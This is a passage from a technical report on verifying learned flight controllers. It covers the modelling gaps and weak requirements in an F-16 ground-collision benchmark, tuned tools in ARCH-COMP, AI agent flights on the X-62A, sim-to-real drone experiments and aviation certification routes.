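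The flat-Earth assumption has little effect over 15 seconds, but assuming flat terrain can change the result. In the default dive, allowing two seconds for the delay and the roll, the height formula puts the bottom of the recovery about 700 feet above the ground. By then the aircraft has travelled about 2,900 feet forward. Ground that rises at 12° or 13° in that direction would remove the whole margin. Ground that slopes down would add to it, so a crash in the simulator could be a safe recovery over a valley.

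Wind can also carry the aircraft higher or lower during the recovery. A downdraught of 40 feet per second that lasts all seven seconds carries it 280 feet lower. Suddenly entering such a downdraught also changes the angle of attack by about 4°, which the simulated inner loop never has to correct.

When a simulated flight leaves the range covered by the wind-tunnel data, the real aircraft may not crash or recover as the simulation predicts. That range is limited in angle of attack and sideslip, and also in speed, which is easy to overlook. The speed limit is about Mach 0.6, but Yancosek and Baheri's dives begin at up to 740 feet per second, or about Mach 0.67, so the fastest ones start outside the valid range. A study should count flights that leave this range separately from crashes and safe flights.

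The model also covers only an aircraft with no payload. Unless the inner loop raises the nose to compensate, an aircraft that weighs 25% more gets only 4 g from the lift that gives the unloaded aircraft 5 g, and its pull-up from the default dive takes about 1,880 feet instead of 1,440. A result for the light, clean aircraft is therefore probably too optimistic for a loaded one.

### Wider ranges do not add missing effects

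Heidlauf and colleagues' harder test cases scale the aerodynamic coefficients to allow for errors in the data and for different payloads. This works well for extra weight, because dividing the aerodynamic forces by 1.25 has nearly the same effect as multiplying the mass by 1.25. Scaling cannot represent a lopsided load, however, because the benchmark's rolling moment in straight flight is zero and stays zero when multiplied. On a real aircraft, a 2,000-pound bomb hanging ten feet out under one wing produces a rolling moment of 20,000 foot-pounds in level flight and 100,000 in a 5 g pull-up.

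Delays show the problem more generally. Take a plant with a controller that pushes x back towards zero:

dx/dt = −kx

For every positive k, x shrinks smoothly. An engineer who is unsure of k could therefore prove the loop stable for a range of ±40%, or for any positive value. Now suppose the controller acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

This loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 10 and a delay of 0.16 seconds, kτ is 1.6, so x swings more and more widely. Varying k in the first equation would not have revealed this swing, because no value of k produces it there.

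*Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), a simulation study of small drones, draws the same distinction and calls for tests against both "parametric and structural" uncertainty in the aerodynamics before any real flight.

One way to account for effects missing from the model is to add an unknown disturbance to the equations and assume only that it stays below some limit. A proof then covers every effect that fits within the limit. The limit has to come from flight data, and a higher limit makes the reachable set grow faster. An engineer who suspects a particular effect, such as a delay, will usually get a tighter result by modelling it directly.

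Varying the parameters can also make a controller look worse than it is. The benchmark's cases let all six coefficients change independently, but a real payload changes them together. A tool could find a crash that happens only with 40% less lift and a 40% stronger nose-down moment, even though there may be no real payload that produces both.

### Requirements that accept a bad recovery

Even a perfect simulator would not help if the requirement were wrong. "Altitude above zero" accepts a recovery that clears the ground by one foot, and it accepts one that pulls 10 g and leaves the pilot unconscious. Adding the g limits from Heidlauf and colleagues' altitude task, with n for the load factor, gives

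always[0, 15] (altitude > 0 and −2 < n < 9)

This still accepts ten seconds at 8.9 g. To limit how long a hard pull lasts, one could add

always[0, 10] eventually[0, 5] (n < 7)

which means that the load factor drops below 7 g at least once in every five seconds. (The 7 g is only an illustration. A real limit would have to come from aviation medicine.)

Needless recoveries are harder to test for. No extra formula can detect them in this benchmark, because every flight starts in a dive that would hit the ground without a recovery. Testing for them requires a second set of initial states, with low passes over hills and steep dives that the pilot is about to pull out of.

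A benchmark that measures only collisions would miss other problems that matter in practice. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry today, cuts the estimated risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive alerts in busy airspace among the reasons why the FAA, the US aviation regulator, paid for a successor. Besides collisions, the successor's designers counted alerts in harmless encounters, reversed advisories, and advisories that made an aircraft cross the other's altitude.

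*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a study in which a pilot said that pilots would probably switch off an automatic ground collision avoidance system after a single mistake. Pilots also want the system's response to be understandable, like Auto GCAS's simple roll and pull. Understandability is hard to write as a formula, though one could require the learned recovery to stay close to a standard manoeuvre.

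In autumn 2025, an AI agent flew the X-62A VISTA in missile-evasion tests with a crew aboard. To turn left, a pilot would bank left and pull back on the stick. According to Aerospace America, the agent instead banked right and pushed forward, so the crew floated out of their seats in negative g before the aircraft went into a dive. A benchmark that requires only that the missile misses would not count this manoeuvre as a fault.

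### Old benchmarks and tuned tools

The networks in ARCH-COMP's 12 neural-control benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons. The benchmarks did not change between 2025 and 2026, so developers can tune their tools to problems they already know. CORA's team adjusted its settings for all the benchmarks. JuliaReach's team chose error tolerances ranging from a billionth on the pendulums to 0.5 on spacecraft docking. Both teams wrote a separate algorithm for VerticalCAS.

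A proof found after tuning is still valid, but the published times are a poor guide to a new problem because they exclude the days or weeks an expert may have spent finding settings that work. A newcomer with a different aircraft should expect slower results and more "unknown" verdicts.

Sasaki and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that several of the problems remain open and that a fixed set lets people compare one year with the next. So far the comparison mostly shows faster proofs. JuliaReach's time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on one cart-and-spring problem and from 16 to 7 seconds on a simple car model after its software libraries were rewritten, partly because of changes to the compiler.

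The organisers could keep the 12 problems for stability and add variants that nobody has seen, such as the same task with a retrained network or a shifted initial set. They could then run each tool on the variants with its existing settings. Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding larger networks.

### AI agents on the X-62A

The most relevant evidence about transfer to a full-size aircraft comes from the X-62A. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) trained AI agents to dogfight in simulated F-16s, and in December 2022 its teams put them in control of the X-62A with a safety pilot on board. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents, including some in which its own agents practised longer-range combat.

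DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It does not describe the differences.

In 2023 the ACE agents flew against crewed F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

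There is no official count of the software revisions this took. The nearest figure is Kohler's total of over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some of these changes may have added features or prepared for the next test, so the total does not measure how wrong the simulator was, but it does show how quickly a verification result can go out of date. AFRL says its team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. A proof about the old network would not cover the new one, and CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to complete the ARCH-COMP quadrotor proof, which involves a far simpler vehicle.

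The 2025 missile-evasion tests, called Have Remy, were designed to study transfer from simulation to a real aircraft. Engineers at Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied dynamics, hoping that the real aircraft's dynamics would fall within that range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the aircraft. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points. The missiles were again simulated.

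Participants agreed that the agents transferred to real flight, and Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate in their simulator the behaviour they saw in the air. If so, the simulator was good enough for finding and fixing faults. Neither account gives measured differences between simulated and real flights, so an outsider cannot tell how closely they matched. The negative-g turn does not show this either, because the simulator may have been wrong, or it may have predicted the turn in a scenario that nobody had watched.

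Until 2026 these tests largely avoided the problem of imperfect sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors as something the X-62A still lacked. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School added an infrared sensor, which tracked a real T-38 jet while an AI agent used the data to intercept it. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* calls the project HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but does not say how many attempts failed. Even 27 successes in 27 independent attempts would show only that the failure rate was below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

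### Comparisons on smaller aircraft

Researchers with small drones publish more detail, partly because their aircraft are inexpensive to replace and not secret. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field experiments with a learned controller on a small fixed-wing drone, the Skywalker X8. It recommends training with simulated delays and measurement noise, two of the effects missing from the F-16 benchmark.

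In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a network steers a small interceptor towards a target. The first flights went badly, and the cause could have been either the controller or the system that located the target. The researchers then tested the controller with virtual targets, six times with a stationary one and eight times with a moving one. The interceptor flew much as it had in simulation, where the rudder had also oscillated heavily. The simulated oscillation was therefore worth taking seriously as a sign of how the real aircraft would behave.

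Two other predictions held up less well in flight. In simulation, approaches from behind the target worked best, but in flight the direction of approach did not clearly matter. Each simulated flight also ended at the target, whereas the real aircraft flew on through it, and in three of the six stationary tests the network then commanded an aggressive manoeuvre to find the target again. A benchmark that stops when the nose rises above the horizon, or after 15 seconds, could miss similar unexpected behaviour.

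Curcio and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much a guarantee means in flight. They flew their two statistically verified networks and, for comparison, a linear controller backed by a mathematical proof. The proof covers only a linear model, so it doesn't account for effects the model omits. One of the networks was trained with 5% noise on its observations and a little noise on its commands.

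All three controllers flew a quadrotor about equally well in a realistic simulator from its manufacturer. On the real quadrotor, the network trained with noise flew the most smoothly and accurately, while the linear controller was slow and failed when a powerful fan blew at the aircraft. The linear controller's proof was correct, but the real quadrotor did not match the model used in the proof.

The real cart and pole showed even larger differences. The table gives the settling time in seconds, converted from control steps, for 20-second trials. A value of 20 probably means the cart never settled.

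| Start (distance from target) | Linear controller, proved (s) | Network (s) | Network trained with noise (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 19.1 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 m | 20.0 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.28 m | 19.3 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 m, with fan | 18.4 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 m, with fan | 19.4 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.28 m, with fan | 2.4 | 20.0 | 1.2 |

Both networks had passed the same statistical check, which showed with 99% confidence that each had at most a 1% chance of failure in simulation, yet one settled about ten times as fast as the other. The check could not be used to rank them on real hardware.

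Changing simulators can also expose a weak controller. Early versions of the quadrotor networks, verified on a much smaller region in a simpler simulator, could not complete the course in the manufacturer's simulator, and at least one crashed. The course may have taken them outside their verified region. Running a controller in a second simulator is still a low-effort test, provided that the two simulators don't share the same data.

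Curcio and colleagues flew only controllers that had passed verification, so their flights cannot show whether a controller that fails in simulation would also fail in reality. Testing this would require flying some of the rejected controllers, ideally on an inexpensive aircraft.

### What regulators accept

Regulators have long accepted simulation as evidence, but they also require evidence that the simulation is accurate. The approval of ACAS Xa, whose advisories come from an optimised table, is an example. According to Katz and colleagues, committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers first agree on a performance standard through two organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, then turn the standard into an order for manufacturers, who must show that their equipment and its installation comply.

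Most of the safety figures come from simulation. The designers of ACAS X drew simulated encounters from statistical models built on nine months of US radar tracks. Flights alone could not replace simulation, because the world's jets fly only about 75 million hours a year. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, the whole fleet would have to fly for about 40 years without a failure.

In two flight-test campaigns, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, which were far too few to measure safety but enough to check the simulation tools and find several faults. Pilots then used the system in ordinary operations for nine months, which led to further changes in its traffic alerts and tracking. The academic F-16 benchmark has had no comparable check against flights of a real F-16.

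Formal proof has a narrower, established role. Hobbs and Li list DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, the main aviation software standard. DO-333 lets developers use proofs as part of the evidence that software meets its requirements. Such a proof can show that a program computes what its designers specified, but not that the specification is safe or that the aircraft model is accurate.

Neural networks fit poorly into this system because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifying systems with neural networks will need new regulatory processes. That year, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Even after publication, the FAA and EASA would each decide whether to accept it, so an applicant should check its status with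 both.

Learned flight controllers face an additional gap because, according to Hobbs and Li, those trained by reinforcement learning still need criteria of their own. They note that early roadmaps, such as the CoDANN reports by EASA and the company Daedalean, mostly deal with networks that recognise things, for example in camera images. They consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certification and point to ASTM F3269, a standard for keeping drones with complex software within safe limits.
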